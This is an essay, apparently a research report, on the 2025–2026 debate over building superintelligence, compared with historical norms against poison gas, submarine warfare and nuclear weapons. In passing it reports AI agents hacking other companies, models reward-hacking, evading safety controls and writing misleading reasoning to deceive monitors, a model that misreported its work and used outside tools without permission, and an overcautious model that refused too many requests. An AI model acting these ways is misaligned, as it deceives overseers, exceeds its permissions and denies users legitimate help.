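The Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama, also signed. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 sentence about extinction, called the signers the broadest group ever to back an open letter about AI safety. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, but the heads of those companies did not.

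A company could in principle meet the safety condition with better engineering, but not the condition about public support. If every expert judged a design safe and most people still did not want it, the ban would stay. The signers did not say who would measure the consensus or how much support would be enough. This probably made signatures easier to collect, because people who expected the ban to last five years and people who hoped it would last forever could both sign.

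Supporters cited a poll in which 64 percent wanted developers to hold off on superhuman AI until they had proved it safe, and only 5 percent favored the existing fast, unregulated development. The poll shows support for a delay, but it is weak evidence of how many people would oppose superintelligence after such a proof, and it didn't measure how much they cared. In the 1950s many Americans favored a rule against first use of nuclear weapons but voted on other grounds.

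### Warnings from company employees

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026) and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed.

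The signers asked for less than many headlines suggested. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, in a text that thezvi reprinted, but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

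The tools matter because no company wants to stop alone. In a June post, which Olson and Schechner covered for the Wall Street Journal, Anthropic had argued that a pause would make sense only if nearly everyone respected it and somebody checked that they did. Anthropic thought this would be harder than verifying nuclear treaties, since "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". A company that kept going while the others stopped could take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to.

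The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, during which its agents had also hacked another company, Modal Labs. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. He then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to protect itself. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders had suggested limiting yearly progress, but now Altman was considering a slower pace because of something his company's models had done.

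The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. He denied that this was a marketing stunt, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct.

Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. His account is the closest equivalent so far to the minutes of closed meetings that historians have for the 1950s, though it is one man's report of other people's conversations. It suggests that some builders have understated the danger in public. Dulles and Eisenhower did something similar when they told reporters that small weapons could spare civilians.

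Sam Marks, another researcher, supported part of the account, writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). He said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers could nudge AI toward better behavior but had no reliable way to align it.

Unlike most critics, Coxon named the goal, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Fortune). He accused them of "gambling with our lives" and called on other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He did not think Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety. But he feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company to accept more risk, as eWeek's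 *Anthropic Researcher Quits* explains. Better safety work at one company would therefore not answer his objection, which was to taking part in the race at all.

Coxon gave up more than the Göttingen physicists had, since he left a job at a company building what he objected to. But eighteen eminent scientists signed the German declaration together, while few of Coxon's colleagues are known to have followed him.

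By November, employees inside the companies were arguing about models that already existed. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought researchers would fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

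Mills describes two technical reasons for the alarm. First, developers use reinforcement learning to reward models for passing tests, and more capable models find more ways to earn the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety controls. Second, monitors have relied on models writing out their reasoning step by step, but the most advanced models now show less of it or write a misleading version. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

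The employees were describing how control was failing in models that were not yet superintelligent, since none surpassed people in virtually every field. The sources were anonymous, and alarmed employees have more reason than others to call a reporter. But both companies replied as if the problem were real. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

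Employees also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would also let a company keep advancing while fewer outsiders could see its progress. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Zuckerberg had made much the same point in August when defending wide release.

### Amodei's proposals to slow down

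Amodei answered the September warnings within days in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access like that of employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls.

His competitors mostly agreed. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed him but policymakers were divided. Altman, Hassabis and Musk were among the supporters, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Some lawmakers thought the proposal was too weak and wanted liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026). Trump resisted the calls for more oversight.

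In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei wanted such speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI with little human involvement. Wu expects Alibaba to reach superintelligence this way. Amodei would slow the process but has not renounced the goal of superintelligence.

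He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He believed that authoritarian states might build AI first, that its benefits were great, and that careful developers could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Amodei's essay also responds to people who see building AI as rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In his view, a responsible company can therefore reduce the danger for everyone by showing that good practices are possible, which other companies will copy to attract staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

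The defense depends mostly on whether careful methods exist. If developers know how to control much smarter systems and only need time, a careful builder reduces the risk. Marks and some of the employees who spoke to Mills think developers do not know how. If they are right, a leading company sets an example of caution while hastening the point at which caution stops working. Amodei's promise to stop does not settle this, because Anthropic would decide when the condition was met, under the commercial pressure that Coxon described.

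The November plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, meaning that a company was trying to get the state to write rules in its favor. Anthropic could probably afford audits more easily than a small competitor could. But a government with the power to block training could block Anthropic's too, and a company that wanted only an advantage over its rivals could have asked for something less risky to itself.

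### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI's most concrete answer was to cancel a product. In August it had adopted new safety practices for its Astra models, while Anthropic was arguing that its own most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treats this as a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public.

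On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

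Giving up a finished and more capable model is a real sacrifice for a company, and few AI developers had done it before. But OpenAI said it would focus on the safety of future models that it expected to be more capable still, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. It had delayed a product by some weeks. OpenAI objected to faults in one model's behavior and did not question building superintelligence in its explanation.

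That month Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. In 2025 Altman had described the arrival of superintelligence as gentle. The builders now talk about danger again and have softened their position on speed. They still defend the goal, and none of the leading figures has hidden it. If the companies kept their strongest models internal, they would be hiding their progress rather than the goal, and outsiders would find it harder to tell how close they were.

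### Bills that name superintelligence

Legislators in Britain and the United States have proposed banning superintelligence by name (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, TIME, 2026). In Britain, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

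Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas put forward the American bill on 23 September, the day after Trump announced the new name for AI at the United Nations. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that only matched people would count, so the definition covers much of what companies call AGI. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,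 Sanders* (2026). OpenAI had found deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, so a strict regulator might have applied the ban to an existing model. The sponsors may have wanted a low threshold to stop developers before it was too late, but they would then have to defend banning more ordinary AI products.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

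Some people in the industry endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path, according to Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, asking for "a more measured approach".

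The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump could still veto it. As of early December 2026, neither the American nor the British proposal had become law, and no other country appears to prohibit superintelligence by name.

### What the goal has cost its supporters

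Most of the trouble AI companies have had since 2025 concerns what their products did, and only a few of their problems can be traced to their declared goal of building superintelligence.

The clearest objection is a lawsuit in which four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court on 12 November 2026 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing new models. Their complaint lists five business practices that they say violate California's unfair competition law, including developing AGI or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). One of the plaintiffs, the Alliance for Secure AI, had found the Sanders bill too sweeping less than two months earlier.

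The plaintiffs rely heavily on the executives' own words, quoting Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". They object that no other industry may treat its own dangerous products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all" (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). No court has ruled on the case, so the companies have so far faced mainly legal fees and bad publicity. If the suit succeeds, it will have punished executives largely for their candor about the danger, and their lawyers may advise them to keep their estimates to themselves.

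Florida has had more effect. Its case began in June as a lawsuit against OpenAI over the safety of an existing product, ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after that filing, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Reuters. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Another lawsuit accuses several AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, so companies now face legal risk both for going too fast and for agreeing to go slower.

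It is hard to measure how many staff the companies have lost over superintelligence. Coxon tied his departure directly to it, and the employees who distrust their executives may leave too. But Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. At Anthropic, at least, talking about danger has probably attracted more people than it has driven away.

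Customers have shown little concern about the goal of building superintelligence. Anthropic updated its main models in early September in response to complaints about cost, data sharing and an overcautious model that refused too many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Investors do not seem to have been put off either. Anthropic sold shares to the public that autumn, and Amodei repeated his call for a slower pace when the shares were listed.

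Voters did not punish the pursuit of superintelligence in the November midterm elections in any way that observers could isolate. Candidates talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though campaign groups that favored safety did well and those that the AI industry backed did poorly. A poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy institute found that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier, but someone who votes against a data center because of its water use has not expressed a view on superintelligence. In 1964,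 by contrast, Johnson's campaign could aim an advertisement at one thing Goldwater had said.

### Fear of accidents and moral stigma

The evidence for an ordinary fear of accidents is much stronger. The employees' letter and Altman's change of tone followed the Hugging Face break-in, and Marks cited the same kind of incident. OpenAI shelved a model because it was unreliable. Florida wants outside oversight. Nearly all of these people would be satisfied, or say they would, if developers could show that their systems were safe.

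Some objections would remain even after such a demonstration. The 2025 signers demanded public support, which is a matter of consent. Coxon's word "gambling" is an accusation of imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, which would be wrong even if the gamble succeeded. Sanders and Casar likewise treat building superintelligence as a serious crime, comparable to making an illegal nuclear weapon, whether or not it has hurt anyone.

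Amodei seems to have heard this objection. In his November essay he recalls "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", a question about his own conduct rather than engineering. By the test Finnemore and Sikkink apply to land mines, his long justification is evidence that he expects some readers to think he should not be doing this work. OpenAI's leaders offered a shorter justification in 2023. Moral disapproval of the work therefore exists and has reached the companies' leaders.

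Stigma harms those who carry it, and so far it has hardly harmed the builders. The president invited them to sign an accord. People still buy their shares and apply to work for them. Even their sharpest critics often stay on good terms with them. Cerón Uribe and Scholz both endorsed a ban, with prison terms, on a technology while working for companies that were trying to build it.

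## Openly defended practices that were later banned, and some that were not

Eisenhower in 1955, like the AI companies in 2026, faced moral disapproval that hardly hurt him. People remember his "bullet" remark because a taboo on using nuclear weapons followed it. If American forces had later used small atomic weapons in Vietnam, the remark would now look like an early description of policy rather than a step toward a taboo.

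Studying only practices that were later banned can make any feature they shared early on look like a sign of the ban. Even if powerful people once openly defended nearly all of these practices, that would help with prediction only if open defense were rarer among practices that governments eventually accepted, and there is little reason to think so. Supporters of military aircraft spoke just as freely as supporters of gas. Tannenwald points out that Dulles and Radford expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary partly because of an old belief that people come to accept any weapon once armies have it. That belief was based on many real cases.

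The "technological temptations" project by the research group AI Impacts has a similar problem. It studies technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but held back from, such as geoengineering and nuclear power. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, uses these cases to explain how restraint works. The cases cannot show how often restraint happens, because the project left out technologies that nobody resisted.

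It is better to choose practices that people openly defended and then see what happened to them. Poison gas, unrestricted submarine warfare, peaceful nuclear explosions and human cloning all had public defenders, but their outcomes differed. They are not a random sample, so the number that were banned is weak evidence of the odds in a new case.

### Poison gas

The Hague Declaration of 1899 prohibited projectiles meant to spread asphyxiating gas. The American Legion's *The World's Red Line* explains that the ban was relatively easy because no one yet had such weapons and they did not seem very important. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, in Belgium. The declaration did not cover cylinders, but both sides were soon firing gas shells as well.

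According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, by 1918 high commands had left the use of gas shells to battlefield commanders, and soldiers regarded gas as one more nuisance, like rats and rain. Gas had become as ordinary as Eisenhower later wanted small nuclear weapons to be.

After the First World War, supporters of poison gas argued that it should remain an accepted weapon. Amos Fries, head of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, wrote in 1919 that people thought gas the most horrible method of warfare, "and yet it is not horrible." He and his colleagues ran a publicity campaign and expected the public to get used to gas as it had to bullets and bombs, according to History News Network's *Why Are Chemical Weapons So Bad?* Earl Atkisson, who had commanded an American gas regiment, complained in 1925 that people accepted blowing men to pieces but were outraged by burned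 skin. Dulles later complained similarly of a "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons.

The best-argued defense of gas warfare came from the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had been wounded in the First World War and had breathed gas until he passed out. In *Callinicus*, Haldane (1925) wrote that mustard gas caused 150,000 casualties in the British army, of whom fewer than 4,000 died and about 700 became permanently unfit. He thought a septic shell wound was far worse than being gassed. He blamed the prohibition of gas on ignorant politicians and on professional soldiers' sentimental attachment to older ways of killing.

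Official casualty figures were less reliable than Haldane supposed. The Trench notes that they left out whole categories of victims and that nobody yet had statistics on long-term harm. Haldane's figures also did not address the main objection. General John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France, told the Senate in 1925 that allowing any gas would open the way to "the possible poisoning of whole populations". Gas had rarely reached civilians during the war, but writers on air power were already proposing to drop it from aircraft.

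At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts concluded that governments could ban gas attacks on cities but not on troops. Elihu Root, a former secretary of state in the American delegation, proposed a complete ban the same day, and the delegates adopted it. The treaty containing the ban failed because France objected to its rules on submarines. In 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned using gas. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) points out that the ban did not cover making or storing it.

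In the United States, more than a thousand members of the American Chemical Society declared the ban on gas a menace to humanity, according to Papers Past. The Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobbied against the protocol and kept it from a Senate vote, according to the nonprofit NTI. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

Armies nevertheless made little use of gas in battle in the Second World War, though Japan used it in China and the Nazis murdered millions of people with it in extermination camps. Roosevelt said in 1943 that "the general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed it. His words were close to those of the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had not ratified, so the norm influenced American officials without legally binding them.

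Roosevelt promised only that the United States would not use gas first, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union had reserved the right to reply in kind, according to the U.S. Department of State's history of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Fear of reprisal was probably the main restraint on using gas. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s despite having ratified the protocol, and Japan used it in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but one of Hitler's chemists told him that the Allies probably had them too.

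Other circumstances favored the ban. Gas had not decided the First World War, so generals gave up little by forgoing it. "No gas" was also a simple rule that a soldier could follow and an enemy could check. Governments did not agree to ban possessing gas weapons until 1993, after Iraq had used gas heavily against Iran.

### Unrestricted submarine warfare

The treaty that France declined to ratify in 1922 also prohibited submarines from attacking merchant ships without warning. Such attacks by Germany had helped bring the United States into the First World War, and in 1918 many people hated the submarine as much as poison gas.

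At the Washington Conference, Lord Lee, who headed the British navy ministry, called submarine warfare murder and piracy. He offered to scrap Britain's entire submarine fleet, about 80,000 tons, if the other powers did the same, but none agreed. Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* shows that American officers had already concluded that Britain wanted the submarine outlawed because it threatened British sea power. Albert Sarraut, for France, said that Germany's conduct gave "reason for condemning [the] belligerent, but not for condemning the submarine". His argument that a weapon is neutral and only its use can be wrong also appeared in the nuclear debate, where it was eventually rejected.

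Captain Castex, a French officer, had gone further in January 1920, writing in a journal published under the French naval staff that Germany had been justified in its submarine campaign. Lee read passages to the conference, and a French admiral called the article a "monstrosity" and repudiated it on behalf of the French navy. Lee had carelessly attributed to Castex a boast about destroying British sea power that came from Castex's summary of German views. But Castex did think the German doctrine largely justified, according to The Spectator (1922). Arthur Balfour, who had led the British delegation, told the House of Commons that Castex approved of sinking liners with their passengers, according to Hansard (1922).

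Castex's open talk therefore had consequences for him, since his own navy disowned him within minutes. By the tests that help to identify a stigma, submarine warfare in 1921 looked about as stigmatized as gas.

The delegates agreed that anyone who broke the rules on attacking merchant ships should be punished as a pirate. France refused to ratify the 1922 treaty, but the naval powers adopted similar rules in London in 1930 and again in 1936. By regulating how submarines could fight, governments also made them respectable. Douglas quotes a judgment that the treaty turned the submarine into "an ordinary ship of war" and removed its stigma as a "murderous and foul weapon".

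Germany and the United States both abandoned the rules in the next war. Germany gradually relaxed its restrictions in the autumn of 1939, and by January 1940 its submarines were sinking ships without warning in large areas around Britain. On 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan.

The American order for unrestricted submarine warfare came quickly because officers had quietly prepared for it. Wisecup (2010), reviewing Joel Holwitt's *Execute Against Japan*, describes a March 1941 memorandum recommending such a campaign. The navy's General Board rejected the memorandum, but Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, kept it. He knew the State Department would never consent, so he did not raise the question, but he let the commander in the Philippines know what he intended.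 No surviving document shows that political leaders took part in the decision. Meanwhile, many submarine captains had trained to avoid merchant ships because they thought sinking one without warning would legally make them pirates.

The norm influenced training and what officers would say to diplomats, but it gave way on the first day of war. Anyone who judged it by public statements in the 1930s would have overestimated its strength, because its opponents had stopped arguing against it while some of them made plans to break it.

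According to CIMSEC's *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”*, the Nuremberg tribunal found after the war that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines, had violated the 1936 rules. The tribunal sentenced him to ten years in prison for other crimes but did not lengthen his sentence for this one, because the British had ordered similar attacks near Norway and the Americans had fought the same way throughout the Pacific.

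The submarine was too useful for the rules on attacking merchant ships to hold. It could starve an island country of supplies, and it was the best weapon a weaker navy had against a stronger one. The threat of reprisal did not deter the United States, which had much less to fear from Japanese submarines than Japan had from American ones. The rules were also hard to follow, because a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship was in danger if the ship had guns. Britain armed its merchant ships, ordered them to ram submarines and told them to report sightings by radio. Germany could then argue that they no longer counted as merchant ships under the rules.

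Douglas's 1974 conclusion that governments are unlikely to limit any weapon that serves their interests is too simple. In 1922 Admiral William Sims correctly predicted that a country facing defeat would use submarines whatever the public thought, but by the same reasoning Germany would have used gas on the battlefield in 1945, and it did not.

Public campaigning may explain part of the difference. A paper described in Princeton SPIA's *New Technologies and Norms of War* (2020) argues that sustained campaigning about gas after the First World War inadvertently prolonged public fear of it, while fear of submarines faded. If so, Fries and other supporters of gas may have undermined their own cause by keeping gas in public discussion.

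### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission set up Project Plowshare to use nuclear explosions for civilian work such as digging canals and harbors and extracting gas. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, was its best-known promoter. In 1958 he went to Alaska to propose blasting a harbor near Point Hope, an Inupiat village on the northwest coast, and is said to have offered to dig it in the shape of a polar bear.

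Plowshare also had a political purpose. Lewis Strauss said in 1958 that publicizing peaceful uses would help make public opinion more favorable to nuclear weapons and tests. His campaign resembled Dulles's, except that Strauss was trying to make the explosions useful to civilians rather than acceptable on a battlefield.

Many Alaskan politicians and newspapers liked the harbor plan, but the villagers did not. Biologists working on the commission's own studies worried that fallout could reach the villagers, because lichens absorb fallout, caribou eat lichens and the villagers ate caribou. The commission shelved the project in 1962. That July, it tested the digging method in Nevada with a 104-kiloton explosion, which left a crater about 1,280 feet wide and spread radioactive dust over several states. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited any explosion that sent radioactive debris across a border,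 which made it very hard to legally dig a canal through Central America with nuclear explosives.

Plowshare then turned to natural gas. Between 1967 and 1973, engineers set off nuclear explosives underground in New Mexico and Colorado to fracture rock and release gas. The explosions released some gas, but it was slightly radioactive and there was little interest in selling it to households. In 1974 Colorado voters required a statewide vote before any further nuclear explosion there. The federal government ended the program in 1977.

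Cost and contaminated products probably did more than moral disapproval to end Plowshare, the US program for peaceful nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union, where villagers and voters had no comparable way to object, carried out more than 120 such explosions between 1965 and 1988. Supporters could claim international approval because the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits of peaceful explosions.

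The distinction between a peaceful nuclear explosive and a bomb eventually proved impossible to defend, because the same device could dig a harbor or destroy one. After India called its 1974 test "peaceful", many governments heard the label as an excuse. In the test ban negotiations of the 1990s, China wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but dropped the demand in 1996. The resulting treaty bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. By 1996 almost nobody wanted to use nuclear explosions for civilian work, so governments gave up little by accepting the ban. Most had already abandoned the idea for practical reasons, and the norm made that choice permanent.

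### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell and the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs. Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, said in January 1998 that he intended to open a clinic to clone people, and presented cloning as a step toward humanity becoming one with God. In 2001 the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, a reproduction specialist based in Kentucky, announced that they would clone babies for infertile couples. Brigitte Boisselier, who ran a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced in December 2002 that a cloned girl had been born, but she never produced any evidence.

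These people had little power to do what they announced. Seed, for example, had no clinic and little money. Their statements were closer to General Gavin's book than to Eisenhower's press conference, and they met with almost universal opposition. Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that cloned Dolly, and the biologist Rudolf Jaenisch argued in 2001 that cloning people would be dangerous and irresponsible, because most animal clones died before or soon after birth and survivors often had serious defects. Other critics objected to manufacturing a child as a copy of someone else, even if the technique were safe.

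Nineteen European countries signed a treaty against human cloning within about a week of Seed's announcement, though they had drafted it before he spoke. Japan passed a ban in 2000 and Britain in 2001, and dozens of countries now prohibit it. The US House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001, but the Senate never passed one.

The American law failed because some legislators wanted to ban all cloning of human embryos, while others wanted to allow it for medical research as long as nobody implanted the embryos in a womb. The same disagreement prevented a treaty at the United Nations, which adopted only a nonbinding declaration in 2005.

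Reproductive cloning was easy to prohibit. Few people wanted it, no army needed it, and a country that abstained gave up no advantage to others. Most scientists who worked on cloning supported a ban, partly because they feared that a deformed child would turn the public against their other research. The strongest disapproval also came before the open talk. Germany had outlawed cloning human embryos in 1990, before anyone could clone an adult mammal, and opinion elsewhere had hardened within weeks of the news about Dolly, so a norm had already formed when Seed made his remarks.

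### An illustrative calculation

The four histories suggest that open talk about a practice is common whether or not the practice is later banned. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much that matters. Suppose powerful people openly defend a practice that no strong norm yet forbids. A norm against it may be forming and eventually succeed, may be forming but fail, or may not be forming at all. Before considering what anyone has said, someone might give these possibilities probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

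To update these probabilities on new evidence with Bayes' rule, we multiply each one by the chance of seeing the evidence if that possibility is true, then divide each product by the total so that the results add up to one. Open talk would be very likely in all three situations, so we assign it chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95. The products are 0.18, 0.27 and 0.475, which add up to 0.925. Dividing by that total gives about 0.19, 0.29 and 0.51, almost the same as before.

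Further evidence would be signs that the speakers are fighting a stigma, such as private complaints like Dulles's in 1953 or a publicity campaign like Fries's. People rarely go to such trouble when nobody disapproves, so the chance of seeing these signs might be 0.6 if a norm is forming and will succeed, 0.5 if one is forming but will fail, and 0.1 if none is forming.

| Possibility | At the start | After open talk | After signs that speakers are fighting a stigma |
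|---|---|---|---|
| A norm is forming and will win | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| A norm is forming and will fail | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| No norm is forming | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

The new evidence raises the probability that a norm is forming from about 50 to 84 percent. But if one is forming, the probability that it will win rises only from 40 to 44 percent.

That result assumes that stigmas that will prevail and stigmas that will fade are almost equally likely to provoke a fight. To make the two outcomes equally probable, evidence would have to be at least one and a half times as likely to appear before a stigma prevails as before it fades, and the histories give little reason to expect that of speech. In the early 1920s, Fries defended gas and Castex defended unrestricted submarine warfare, though most people condemned both. In the next war, gas stayed mostly off the battlefield while unrestricted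 submarine warfare returned. Nobody could have predicted this by comparing their statements. It would have been more useful to ask who could retaliate, how much an admiral or general would lose by obeying the rule, and whether anyone could tell when an enemy had broken it.

Sometimes the person who talks openly prevails. Climate scientists long avoided research on artificially cooling the planet, partly for fear of encouraging it. In 2006 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on using particles in the upper atmosphere to do this. According to Korzekwa, he broke the taboo, and the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years.

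## What the two periods share and where they differ

Fries defended gas and Castex defended submarines when most people condemned both weapons. Gas and submarines were later treated differently, mainly because the weapons themselves were different. Similar talk about nuclear weapons in 1955 and superintelligence in 2025 therefore means little unless the two technologies are also alike in ways that affect whether a norm forms. The table uses the same four questions to compare statements about using nuclear weapons, building them, and building superintelligence.

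| | Using nuclear weapons, 1950–1964 | Building nuclear weapons, 1950–1960 | Building superintelligence, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who spoke, and with what power? | Truman and Eisenhower could order a strike; Goldwater could not | Truman and de Gaulle could order the work; Adenauer needed his allies to agree | Company heads can fund and direct the work; Trump can help or hinder it |
| Routine or defended? | Routine, though Truman and Eisenhower volunteered moral limits | Truman called it a duty, de Gaulle an achievement, Adenauer better artillery | Defended against the charge of risking extinction in 2023 and again in 2026; mostly a promise in between |
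| What did it cost? | Truman lost some of an ally's trust; Eisenhower lost little; Goldwater probably lost votes | Truman and de Gaulle lost little at home; Adenauer had some embarrassing weeks | Lawsuits and a few resignations, with little sign of lost investors, customers or recruits |
| What came next? | By 1957 Dulles admitted that world opinion was not ready; in 1964 Johnson denied that any nuclear weapon was conventional | The United States and France built theirs; West Germany got launchers for American warheads | Several company heads want to go slower; none has dropped the goal |

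AI companies' statements about superintelligence look more like 1950s talk of building nuclear weapons than talk of using them, such as Eisenhower's "bullet" remark. In 1950, Truman drew far less criticism for announcing work on the hydrogen bomb than for his remark about using atomic bombs in Korea. If a president could talk about building such weapons with little backlash less than five years after Hiroshima, it is no surprise that chief executives can now do the same with superintelligence. The mild reaction is weak evidence either way about whether a norm against building it will emerge.

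### How far the likenesses go

In both periods, powerful people described something drastic in familiar terms. Eisenhower compared nuclear weapons to bullets, Adenauer compared them to artillery, and Altman wrote of a "gentle" singularity. The minutes of March 1953 show that Eisenhower was working against a taboo on nuclear weapons that he had already acknowledged in private. Nobody has published anything comparable about Altman, who may only have wanted to calm readers. Trump's "Super Intelligence" is a poorer match because he applied an alarming term to ordinary software.

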